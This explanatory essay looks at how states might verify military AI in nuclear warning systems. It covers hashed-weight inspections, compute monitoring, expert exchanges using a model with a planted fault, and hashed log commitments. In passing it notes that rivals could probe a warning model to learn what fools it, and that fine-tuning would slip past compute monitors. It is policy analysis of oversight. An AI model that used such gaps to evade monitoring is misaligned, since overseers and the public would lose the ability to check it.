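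Fujimoto and Benz propose that states agree on which parts of a military AI system (weights, code, training data or logs) inspectors may examine, using methods that preserve secrecy. In one possible version, a state gives its rival a hash of a model's weights. Both states then run agreed tests on a computer they both trust, which reports only whether the model passed. An inspector later checks that the model in service has the same hash. Researchers have designed warhead inspections on a similar principle, with a device that measures the warhead and shows the inspector only a red or green light.

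The first difficulty is that no computer exists that every nuclear state would trust. The inspector would also have to enter a warning centre to check the hash, and the host could still keep a different model elsewhere. The test itself could be dangerous, because a rival that can submit sensor patterns and learn which ones the model misreads would learn how to deceive the warning system. And a pass would be weak evidence because, as Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge, no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

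They also suggest monitoring the computing power that states use for military AI. They expect computing power to track risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, but nobody has tested this. There is a further problem for the uses considered here. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training Llama 3.1's largest model took about

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 4 × 10^25 operations.

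Fine-tuning all the model's weights on 10 million tokens of military reports would take 1.5 million times less computation than its original training. Monitors would almost certainly detect the original training but would be unlikely to detect the fine-tuning, which is the step that would turn a public model into a military one.

The obstacles are political as much as technical. Panda and McKeon consider politics the main barrier throughout the history of nuclear verification. The last treaty limiting US and Russian warheads, New START, expired in February 2026. Critics of arms control argue that openness can expose weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, urged American negotiators in November to consider what information they could expect from China in return for sharing their own. States have also failed for decades to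 agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. In biology, as in AI, private companies do much of the work and most of the technology has civilian uses.

Statements of intent are easier to obtain. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control a valuable first step. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* says it shows a shared intent but would not call it an agreement, because it is only the same sentence in two accounts of a meeting. Neither country can check whether the other keeps to it.

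Experts could meanwhile prepare methods for a time when governments want them. Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange". There is a good precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their techniques. An AI equivalent could use an ordinary open-weight model with a planted fault. Both sides would learn how often inspectors found the fault without revealing anything about their own systems.

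States could also prepare for a model's failure. Fujimoto and Benz fear that a country whose AI caused an accident could not explain it convincingly, and want communication arrangements in place before such systems enter service. Each side could send the other a daily hash of its warning system's log. After a false alarm, the sender could release the relevant entries and prove that it had not rewritten them. The receiver would still have to trust that the original entries were accurate, and the sender would have to agree, perhaps within minutes, to reveal part of its warning system to a rival.
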